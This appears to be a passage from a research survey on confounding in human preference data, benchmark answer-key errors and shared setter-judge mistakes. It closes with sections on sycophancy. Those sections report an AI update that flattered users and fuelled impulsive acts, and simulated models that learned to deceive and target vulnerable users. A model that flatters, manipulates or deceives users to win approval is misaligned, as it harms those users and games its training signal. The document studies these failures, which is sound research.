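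Differences between raters can also cause harm without confounding. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects verdicts but that the reward model doesn't receive. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot with mostly high-income customers, who would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which harms low-income students far more than it benefits the others. Income is hidden context here even if rich and poor students ask identical questions, and it becomes a confounder if it also affects what they ask.

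Random assignment would not solve the grant problem, because votes record which answer people prefer but not how much the choice matters to them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also concludes that developers cannot learn the average reward across different users from anonymous preferences.

### An experiment with two aims

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied confounding using Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which the rater's aim (helpfulness or harmlessness) influenced both the prompt and the verdict. They wanted to predict what a rater focused on helpfulness would prefer on a provocative prompt, and what a rater focused on harmlessness would prefer on an ordinary one.

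The original data contain no such verdicts, so they used synthetic ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues had produced these by having GPT-3.5 judge existing pairs of responses by the opposite aim. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mixed the human and synthetic verdicts in different proportions. They described each mixture by ρ, the share of examples in which the type of prompt matched the rater's aim *C*:

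$$\rho = P(\text{type}(X) = C)$$

At ρ = 1, aim and prompt type match perfectly, as in the original data. At ρ = 0.5, they are unrelated, so there is no confounding. Each training set had 30,000 examples, half for each aim.

The team trained three kinds of reward model on numerical representations of the texts from a Llama model:

- The base model receives the text and the rater's aim together and produces a score.
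- The multihead model first turns the text into a set of features without using the aim. It then has two separate output parts, or heads, one that scores helpfulness and one that scores harmlessness.
- The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the aim from those features. Training changes the features to make the guess fail, which discourages the model from relying on the type of prompt.

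The table gives their accuracy in percent on new examples, where guessing would score 50:

| ρ in training | Mismatched: base | Mismatched: multihead | Mismatched: adversarial | Matched: base | Matched: adversarial |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 68.4 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| 0.8 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 67.9 |
| 0.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 67.6 |
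| 0.6 | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 61.3 | 67.3 |
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 66.3 |

When aim and prompt type matched perfectly in training (ρ = 1), all three models scored below 55 percent on mismatched cases. A developer who tested only on matched cases would have missed this, since the adversarial model scored 68.4 percent on them. The adversarial design didn't help on mismatched cases, where the model did slightly worse than the base model. Without mismatched examples in training, the model has no data showing how the two aims differ on the same type of prompt.

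Mismatching just one training example in ten raised the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched cases by 5.4 percentage points, more than half of the total improvement between ρ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. Its advantage over the base model was largest at ρ = 0.8, at 4.6 points. Full randomisation reduced its accuracy on matched cases by only 2.1 points.

The adversarial design carries a risk in other settings because it discourages any feature that predicts the rater's aim, including features of the task that should affect the verdict. If technical questions did need more detail, removing signs that a question was technical could make the reward model worse.

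The synthetic verdicts also make the size of the improvement uncertain. When GPT-3.5 judged by the same aim as the original worker, it agreed with the worker 63 percent of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had. Lowering ρ added more of GPT-3.5's verdicts to the training data, and the mismatched test cases used its verdicts too. Some of the gain may therefore have come from learning patterns specific to GPT-3.5's verdicts. The experiment is good evidence that missing overlap causes failure, but weaker evidence about how real people with different aims would judge each other's tasks.

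The models also had the advantage of receiving each rater's aim in training and testing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that developers usually can't observe users' aims directly. The researchers set ρ themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how strong confounding is in any real chatbot's data.

### When the correlation is useful

A developer might reasonably want to keep the rule from the expert and novice example, because the type of question is a useful clue to who is asking. If the users resemble the raters, detailed answers to technical questions and short answers to everyday ones suit the person asking 78 percent of the time. The randomly assigned verdicts favour detail on both kinds of task, by 55 percent to 45, and an assistant that always gave detailed answers would suit people only 55 percent of the time. An assistant that knew for certain who was asking could reach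 85 percent.

This objection is correct about prediction. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that comparisons encode how likely people are to prefer one response to another given the prompt, however the data arose. With *c* for the rater's trait, the self-judged and randomly assigned data give two different averages:

$$P_{\text{self}}(\text{detail}\mid x)=\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,P(\text{detail}\mid x,c)$$

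$$P_{\text{random}}(\text{detail}\mid x)=\sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{detail}\mid x,c)$$

The self-judged average weights each group by its share of the people who set that task, while the random average uses each group's share of the whole population.

The self-judged average correctly predicts users' verdicts if two conditions hold. For each kind of task, the people who bring it must have the same mix of relevant traits as the raters who set it, and people with the same trait must judge it the same way. The overall mix of tasks can change. If technical questions rose from half of all prompts to four fifths, the prediction for those questions would remain right if experts still asked 90 percent of them.

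The rule fails when different people start asking the same kind of question. In the example, most people who ask technical questions want detail only if more than three sevenths of them (about 43 percent) are experts. If a hospital offers the assistant to patients, and experts ask only 10 percent of the technical questions there, detailed answers would suit 27 percent of the people asking and short ones 73 percent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that ignoring differences between raters can leave a policy poorly suited to its target population.

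The conditions are most plausible when a product's own users set and judge the tasks and the developer trains the next version for those same users. They are less plausible when contractors invent the prompts, because a contractor who writes a medical question for pay may not want the same answer as a worried patient. Even with a product's own users, the conditions can appear to hold because the people the assistant serves badly have left. If novices with technical questions give up on it, a larger share of the remaining votes will favour detail.

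Good average predictions also don't help people who are unusual for the kind of task they bring. In the example, the conditions hold exactly when the users resemble the raters, but even then, novices with technical questions get an answer that suits them only 20 percent of the time.

The harmlessness data provide a real example of a useful correlation. Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained preference models on the original combined labels. These models scored responses to harmful prompts by harmlessness and responses to other prompts by helpfulness, which most developers would want. To study hidden context, the team had to break the connection between the type of prompt and the labelling aim, so they relabelled half of the data by the opposite aim.

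In that case the developer wants the type of prompt to decide which aim applies, whoever is asking. Users don't need to have the same aims as red-teamers for this rule to work, but the reward model must recognise harmful prompts correctly. It could apply the wrong aim if a prompt disguises a harmful request as an ordinary one.

### When the rater's aims are unknown

Research from 2026 has clarified what developers can learn without knowing raters' traits, but it has not solved the problem of raters writing their own prompts. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) recommend more work on methods such as sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong a hidden influence would have to be to change a conclusion, and partial identification, which finds the range of answers compatible with the data.

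The expert and novice example shows how wide that range can be. Half of the raters wrote technical prompts, and 83 percent of them preferred detail. The other half never judged a technical task, so the share of them who would prefer detail on one could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The share among all raters could therefore be anywhere from 41.5 to 91.5 percent. A developer can't even conclude from the data that most people prefer detail on technical tasks. That conclusion would be wrong if fewer than 17 percent of the raters who wrote everyday prompts wanted detail on technical ones. In the example the true figure is 27 percent, but a developer wouldn't know that.

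Asking the same person twice can reveal hidden differences between raters. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that raters may split evenly between two answers because everyone is choosing at random, because two groups firmly disagree, or because people see no difference but have to pick one. Anonymous votes can't distinguish between these causes. The researchers prove that lasting differences between people make two raters disagree with each other more often than one rater disagrees with their own earlier verdict.

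With random assignment in the expert and novice example, two different raters would disagree on a technical task 49.5 percent of the time, and one rater judging it twice would give different verdicts 25 percent of the time. The gap of 24.5 percentage points is evidence that there are different kinds of rater. If 90 percent of the judges were experts, as in the self-judged data, the gap would be only 8.8 points, so confounding hides part of the evidence for the trait that causes it. If only the person who posed a task judges it, a developer also has no second person's verdict to compare. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data, and they assume that the mix of raters is the same for every question.

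*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes another way to detect hidden context, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one score. In one version, the text explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent when Siththaranjan and colleagues combined them. The lower figure correctly indicated that something was missing. However, the team had already relabelled half of the examples, so the prompt no longer revealed the aim. The same test would probably have raised less concern on the original data, where the prompt did reveal the aim.

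Offering raters three responses instead of two can help identify groups with different tastes. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) consider two equally large groups with exactly opposite tastes. Every comparison of two responses splits their votes evenly, so one vote per person can't identify the groups, but choices among three responses can under certain conditions. In a test with simulated personalities, their method predicted the choices of two opposite groups with 51.5 and 55.0 percent accuracy from pairs, and 58.4 percent for both from sets of three. Models given each person's group reached 76.0 and 77.3 percent.

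One condition is that raters' tastes are unrelated to the prompts they receive. Chidambaram and colleagues justify this by saying that developers assign prompts to annotators at random. Chatbot users who write their own prompts violate that condition, so adding a third response would not by itself remove confounding.

Some methods try to infer the missing trait. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) sorts recommendation data into overlapping groups that stand in for an unobserved influence, then adjusts for them. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a model can infer a new person's preferences from a few of their comparisons. This could help if those comparisons cover different kinds of task. If an expert has only asked technical questions, their choices can't show whether they also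 want detail on everyday ones.

Raters could also explain their choices, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trains reward models with short reasons for preferences, such as preferring one sequence of actions because it picks up the large box. The reasons are meant to stop the model from relying on features that merely accompany the preferred choice. They could also reveal a rater's aims, though the method was not designed for that. For example, a rater might write that they chose the longer answer because they needed the exact dosage for work.

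In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about users who perceive outcomes with a bias. For one fixed kind of bias, a biased user can behave exactly like an unbiased user in a different environment, so observing their choices can never tell the two apart. Deliberately changing the outcomes can expose confirmation bias, but not every fixed bias. The model covers repeated choices with rewards, not people who write prompts, but the difficulty is the same as in the expert and novice example, where two different worlds produce identical data.

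A practical start would be to record which verdicts come from the same person. Cai and Li already use each user's history to estimate how attentive they are, and a developer could use such records to compare one person's verdicts on technical and everyday tasks. In the example, if each rater judged many of their own prompts, the comparison would show that experts prefer detail on both. This works only if enough people bring both kinds of task and their tastes don't change with their reason for asking. Tastes may change, for example, when a doctor wants every detail for a patient's case but a quick answer about their own cold.

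## What benchmarks show about authors who write their own answer keys

Someone who writes both a test question and its answer key sets the task and decides in advance which responses will score. Benchmarks, the fixed tests that researchers use to compare models, contain many thousands of such questions. The key doesn't change, so other people can answer a question without seeing the key and then compare their answers with the author's. Some datasets also record who wrote each question, so researchers can measure an author's influence.

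Benchmarks only partly resemble training on human feedback. A flattering or confident response can sway a judge who reads it, but not an answer key written beforehand. Most test questions also have a correct answer that doesn't depend on what the author thinks, so the author can be wrong in a way that someone who prefers the friendlier of two notes declining a wedding invitation can't. Benchmarks therefore provide good evidence about authors' habits and factual mistakes, but very little about differences in taste.

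### Models that learn an author's habits

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) used three datasets written by paid workers to test whether models learn the habits of the people who write the questions. For MNLI, a worker read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. For OpenBookQA, workers turned a scientific fact into a multiple-choice question, including the wrong options. For CommonsenseQA, workers wrote questions connecting two everyday concepts.

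The researchers trained BERT, a small language model by current standards, on each dataset twice. The second time, they added a code for the author to every example. They also tested how well BERT did on authors whose work it had not seen in training:

| | MNLI | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Examples | 402,517 | 5,457 | 11,096 |
| Authors | 380 | 84 | 132 |
| Share written by the top five authors | 22% | 53% | 70% |
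| Accuracy without the author's code | 82.9% | 52.2% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy with the author's code | 84.5% | 56.4% | 55.3% |
| Change on unseen authors (points, five groups) | −4.6 to +2.5 | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 |

An author's code contains no information about science, so the gain of 4.2 points on OpenBookQA must come from something about the author. For example, one author might usually make the correct option the longest. The gain on CommonsenseQA could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.12), but the other two gains are statistically significant.

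BERT could often identify an example's author from the text alone. Geva and colleagues trained it to recognise the five most prolific authors in each dataset. Its scores on CommonsenseQA ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.8 for the author who wrote 24 percent of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for the MNLI authors.

To test BERT on unseen authors, the researchers held out five groups of five people who had each written few questions. They compared BERT's accuracy on each group's questions with its accuracy on a random sample of the same size. On OpenBookQA, BERT did worse on all five groups. The largest drop, 23 points, was based on only about 44 questions and varied considerably between runs. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain large drops in all five groups.

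A fall in accuracy could also mean that the unseen authors wrote harder questions. To separate difficulty from unfamiliar habits, the researchers trained BERT on everyone else's questions and tested it on one author's, repeating this for each of the top five authors in each dataset. They then moved 10, 20 or 30 percent of the author's questions into the training data, removing the same number of other questions to keep its size constant. Accuracy should rise if BERT had not learned the author's habits, but change little if the questions were inherently hard.

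Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five authors in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. It hardly changed on MNLI, so differences between authors there seem to come mostly from how difficult their examples were. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model depended less on any one author because MNLI is large and its examples are spread more evenly across authors.

The experiment rules out difficulty as the main explanation, but it doesn't show which habits matter. An author who often repeats topics would produce the same rise as one with a distinctive style. Either way, a score on familiar authors' questions overstates how well the model handles questions from anyone else.

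### Habits that come from the instructions

Authors who have never met can share habits if they have read the same instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets and the example questions that workers saw before writing their own. They looked for the most common word pattern in each dataset's examples. In Quoref, about 36 percent of the examples asked for a name, in phrases such as "What is the name", and so did almost 60 percent of the questions that workers then wrote.

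On average, the dominant pattern appeared in 73 percent of the examples and about 61 percent of the workers' questions. In one set of questions about how long events last, all the examples used "how long", and so did 88 percent of the questions, even though there are several ways to ask about a duration. When Parmar and colleagues collected questions for two of the datasets without showing any examples, the dominant patterns became much rarer. This is strong evidence that the examples caused much of the repetition, though some tasks may naturally call for a certain phrase.

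The repetition also affected models. The team trained two sizes of the language model T5 only on questions that followed the pattern. Across the six datasets used to test both sizes, the smaller model scored 8.6 points lower on questions without the pattern than on questions with it, and the larger one scored 4.4 points lower. Training on all the data shrank the gaps to 5.2 and about 1.5 points.

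These results suggest that the drops Geva and colleagues measured are a poor guide to the size of the problem in current models, which are far larger than either version of T5. But the conditions that caused those drops can still arise in training on human feedback. For example, a small group of workers produced most of Anthropic's early preference data, and a reward model trained on such data can learn the workers' habits, as BERT did with its annotators.

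Geva and colleagues recommend testing models on authors who did not contribute to the training data. This would reveal habits particular to one author, but not patterns that come from the instructions, because the new authors would have read the same examples. Hiring a different judge has the same weakness if the judge and the task author follow the same guidelines.

People can share tendencies for other reasons too. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) reports that native English speakers labelled 20 percent of a set of Wikipedia comments as personal attacks, while non-native speakers labelled 14 percent of the same comments as attacks. The study covers labelling, not question writing, but it suggests that replacing one native speaker with another may leave a bias in place.

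### What disagreement with a key means

When a second expert rejects an author's answer, the key may be wrong, the question may have more than one defensible answer, or the second expert may be mistaken. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) adds that a model can lose marks because of faulty grading even when the question and the key are sound.

GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, shows how much the second expert's mistakes can matter. Its developers paid experts to write questions and had other experts in the same field, called validators, answer them. The validators matched the author's key 65 percent of the time. The developers read the validators' comments and found that the validator had acknowledged a mistake in a quarter of the disagreements. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 65 + 0.25 × 35, or about 74 percent. The other 26 percent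 could be flawed questions or mistakes that the validators did not acknowledge.

Most researchers use a smaller "diamond" set. It contains only questions that both validators answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake. This filter removes most disagreements, but agreement doesn't prove that a question is sound. One physics question contained a wrong term and a wrong coefficient, yet an expert could still find the intended answer by eliminating the other options.

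*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the pattern of many models' answers to look for questionable keys, and flagged only 6 of 165 questions from GPQA's diamond set. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones settled on the same plausible option instead of the key. The question's author may have chosen the wrong answer or written a very good decoy, and the models' answers alone can't show which. The paper's main analysis assumed that GPQA's keys were correct.

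### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, has had more public scrutiny than most benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organised it and describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, each with an answer and a written solution. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes.

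A short-answer question could enter only if every leading model tested failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed this check and went to human reviewers.

Filtering out questions on which models match the answer key raises the share of wrong keys, because a correct answer will not match a wrong key. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and that models correctly answer 80 percent of the other 950. The filter keeps the remaining 190. If it also keeps 95 percent of the questions with wrong keys, or about 48, the share of wrong keys rises from 5 to 20 percent.

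The human review was not designed to catch all of these. Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The organisers later ran a public scheme for reporting errors and two audits of 200 questions each, in which students from leading American universities solved the questions. Organisers, auditors and the original authors discussed each suspected error until they agreed. After the second audit, the organisers estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of the public questions.

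Estimates for biology and chemistry were higher. FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, concluded in 2025 that about 30 percent of the exam's answers in these subjects were probably wrong. The organisers then commissioned their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. They found disagreement on about 18 percent of the questions when several reviewers considered each one and the author could reply. The figure rose to 25 percent when one dissenting reviewer was enough to count as disagreement.

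Some of those dissenters were probably weaker validators. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an old paper or basic concept that confirmed the author's answer, and the others had missed it. Other reviewers looked for proof of an answer when the task was only to pick the most plausible option. But the lower figure also depends partly on authors' judgments of their own keys, and an author may win an argument by being more persistent or more specialised than the reviewer. The true share of faulty questions in the sample could be above or below 18 percent.

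Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*, using outside experts, their own reviewers and repeated attempts by several models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

These figures don't mean that 73 percent of the exam was faulty. The 1,143 revised questions include some where only the written solution needed correction, which has no effect on a model's score. Among the questions that the team did not accept unchanged, about half had a valid answer. The reason for rejecting the others varied by subject:

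- In mathematics, 37 percent of the answers were invalid, and in biology and medicine 38 percent. Reviewers in these subjects could usually decide whether a key was right.
- In physics, engineering and the humanities, fewer than 30 percent of the answers were clearly valid, but reviewers left roughly two thirds to three quarters undecided.

It can be hard to tell a wrong answer key from an ambiguous question, as one correction shows. The question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. It asked what acceptance rate to expect if both models were the same. The author answered "less than 1", because computer chips may carry out the two sets of calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, the theoretical rate. An engineer who has run this check might defend the original answer, so the fault may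 lie in the question, which did not specify theory or practice.

The corrections raised models' scores considerably. On text-only questions where the team had changed the problem or the answer, accuracy rose from between 8 and 20 percent to between 43 and 52 percent. Many of the original "errors" had evidently been correct answers. Across all the text-only questions, the gains were about 8 to 12 points:

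| Model | Original exam (%) | Corrected exam (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 |

The faulty keys lowered every model's score but did not put any models in the wrong order, though Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max had originally tied. A benchmark with many wrong keys can therefore still rank models usefully, but this isn't guaranteed. *Fantastic Bugs* describes another benchmark on which DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after a revision.

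Some of the gain may come from how the team found errors. Reviewers saw where models' answers differed from the key, so they had more reason to question a key in those cases than when the models' answers matched a wrong key. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this bias but doesn't remove it.

### Corrections to other benchmarks in 2026

Expert review before publication can miss a large share of errors. The research organisation Epoch AI had mathematicians review every problem in FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics, and second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 a review assisted by AI flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes an update released that June, which addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems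 and left 338 problems in the full dataset. The three figures may not count the same kinds of error, but they differ enough to cast doubt on the original reviews.

In medicine, the way models disagree with a key gives some indication of what is wrong. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 answered 612 test questions itself and then rated their keys, without seeing the other models' answers. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined every objection. The results differed between two groups of questions:

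- On 445 questions, the four leading models disagreed with one another. The second reviewer upheld 60 objections. In 39 cases the question was ambiguous or flawed, and in 15 another answer was equally defensible. Only four keys were wrong and two were outdated.
- On 94 questions, none of the 12 models matched the key, but at least eight agreed on a different answer. The second reviewer upheld 59 objections, and in 45 of those cases chose the same answer as the models.

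A key is thus more suspect when models agree on another answer than when their answers are scattered. But the audit itself relied on models, so the auditor may have made the same mistakes as the other models. The paper released the disputed questions so clinicians could check them.

*BioEVAL* (2026) mixed the 20 bioengineering questions that models found hardest with 20 that every model had answered correctly, and asked human experts to review them all. The experts recommended keeping 19, revising 19 and removing two. They attributed many of the near-universal failures to unclear wording, such as "least important", or to several defensible answers, rather than to the knowledge required. A developer who treats every failed question as a gap in the model's knowledge could therefore end up training the model to guess what the question's author had in mind.

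Authors can find some errors if they have to work through the answer. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), contributors to a workshop wrote out a solution to each of their questions, and several found mistakes in their original answers. Five models also attempted each question. Many authors changed the question after reading the models' responses, and some changed the answer, even when the question was already hard enough to qualify. Like judges in training on human feedback, these authors had seen the responses before settling on their answer keys, so a persuasive wrong response could have influenced them.

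## Errors that setter and judge share

A shared error is a false belief or missing skill that shapes a question and also keeps the person judging the answer from seeing what is wrong with it. This can happen when one person sets and judges a task, or when two people who hold the same false belief split the work. Working through an answer can expose a slip, but not a false belief that the setter also relies on when checking the work.

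An outside judge makes mistakes too, but they may fall on different answers. Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, each with a serious flaw, and the setter and an outside judge each miss 20 percent of the flaws. If their misses are independent, both people miss 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). If their misses overlap completely, both miss 20 percent. With *m* for the miss rate and ρ for the correlation between their misses, the general formula is

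$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

so a correlation of 0.5 gives 12 percent.

Replacing the setter with the outside judge would still leave 20 flaws undetected. The 4 percent figure applies when an objection from either person counts. But a setter who holds a false belief keeps posing questions that depend on it, which makes the flaws it hides more common. On those questions the setter may miss nearly every flaw, while an independent judge would still miss only a fifth.

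### How one mistake enters twice

The most direct way for setter and judge to share an error is through a question with a false premise. In one test message from *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026), a student has based a college application essay on the claim that colleges with gender-inclusive housing have fewer student mental health crises. The claim is unsupported, and the student only half remembers it from an advocacy group. Someone who believes the claim will probably prefer an answer that polishes the essay to one that tells them to start again.

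People can also miss their own errors by choosing tests that should produce a yes if they are right. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two", tried 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, heard yes each time and announced the wrong rule. The real rule was any three numbers in ascending order. Trying 1-2-3, which their guess ruled out, would have exposed the mistake because the answer would also have been yes.

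The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha defended this habit, which they called positive testing, in 1987. They argued that it often works well, especially when what a person is looking for is rare. Suppose that, out of 10,000 cases, the guess and the true rule each cover 100, with 60 in both. A case picked from inside the guess then has a 40 percent chance of exposing the error, compared with 0.4 percent (40 in 9,900) for a case picked from outside it. Positive tests failed in Wason's task because the guess lay entirely inside the true rule, so every positive test got a yes.

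Their defence depends on being told correctly when a guess is wrong. Wason could do this because he knew the rule, but people who judge their own tests answer from the belief they are testing. For example, a setter who thinks that "an" goes before every word starting with a vowel letter might test an agent on "apple" and "egg". The agent will pass whether it has learned this spelling rule or correctly goes by sound. If the setter then tries "university", they will mark the correct answer, "a university", as a mistake.

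An agreeable assistant can have a similar effect on the person using it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats this as a sampling problem. If the assistant picks evidence to fit what the user already believes, the user hears more support for the belief without learning whether it is true.

People who lack a skill are also limited in what they ask. They may keep to tasks they can check, and how much this harms training depends partly on whether practice on easy tasks carries over to harder ones. They may also overlook the question that matters. For example, a beginner who has never heard of data leakage, where test data gets into the training data, asks how to raise a model's accuracy and is delighted by a "fix" that raises it through leakage.

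In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices debugged machine-learning code with an assistant's help. A highly sycophantic assistant reinforced their misconceptions and led them to rely on it too much, and they performed poorly. Most did not notice the sycophancy.

The remaining route is that people may prefer an answer because it agrees with them, even when they have the skill to find its flaw. Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to give such answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define it as inappropriate agreement, since agreeing with a user who is right is correct.

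### What preference data reward

Early evidence that judges reward agreement came from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) described each pair of responses with 23 features and used a regression to estimate how each feature affected the worker's choice. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of which response workers chose. Truthfulness also helped. The analysis did not separate cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong, so the finding about matching beliefs is hard to interpret.

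Bhattacharjee and colleagues made that separation in three datasets. A language model identified the claims in each user's message, judged whether they were valid, and placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 other examples, its verdict on whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three researchers 92 percent of the time. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

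| User's claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement therefore comes from cases where the user is right. When the team counted only inappropriate agreement, the gaps shrank to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. This seriously weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter people because people generally prefer flattery.

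The exception is Chatbot Arena, whose visitors strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Anthropic's workers also judged their own tasks but showed a gap of only 3.4 points, so self-judging alone does not seem to explain the result. Community Alignment is not a clean contrast, because its annotators first judged answers to prepared prompts and then wrote prompts of their own (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). The three datasets also differ in their models, instructions and users.

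Some groups are also small. The team reported any group with more than 100 comparisons, and at that size chance could easily make a gap 14 points too high or too low. Even within Community Alignment the pattern varies, since American annotators favoured the more agreeable response to invalid factual claims by 10.1 points.

### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Training can turn a weak preference for agreement into a much stronger tendency. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analyse how in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). In their idealised version of training, the policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by an exponential of its reward and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that the starting model agrees with a false premise with probability *p*, and that every agreeing response earns Δ more reward than every correcting one. If β is the strength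 of training, the probability of agreement becomes

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta\Delta}}{p\,e^{\beta\Delta} + 1 - p}$$

If judges pick the agreeing response 62 percent of the time, Δ is about 0.5 under the Bradley-Terry model. A model that initially agrees 30 percent of the time then agrees 41 percent of the time when β is 1, and 76 percent when β is 4. A model that starts at 1 percent reaches only 7 percent when β is 4, so a model that reliably corrects the premise before this stage has some protection.

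Real rewards vary from one response to the next, so the researchers also measured them. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The researchers then generated several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they generated more responses per prompt, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

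Shapira and colleagues also propose an "author-coupling conjecture" about people who judge their own tasks. A judge might favour responses that agree with the prompt's writer because agreement feels supportive, or because the judge shares the writer's false belief. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the writer also judges the responses, and using separate judges should reduce it. The researchers did not test this; their experiments used existing reward models.

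### Training on users' approval

According to OpenAI, users' approval of replies to their own messages helped make an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

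The tests before release had a similar weakness. A small group of users seemed to like the new version, and the automatic tests looked good, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

This is good evidence that users can approve of a change that its developer later considers harmful. It is weaker evidence about thumbs-up ratings in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The company also did not report whether the people who approved held false beliefs or just enjoyed the agreement.

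Experiments suggest that people do enjoy sycophancy. In a regression reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who received sycophantic responses rated them 0.38 points higher in quality and said they were more likely to return. They also felt 1.08 points more strongly that they had been in the right, and were less willing to repair the damage.

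Simulations can isolate the effect of approval because the researcher controls both the users and the training. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target the vulnerable ones while treating the rest properly.

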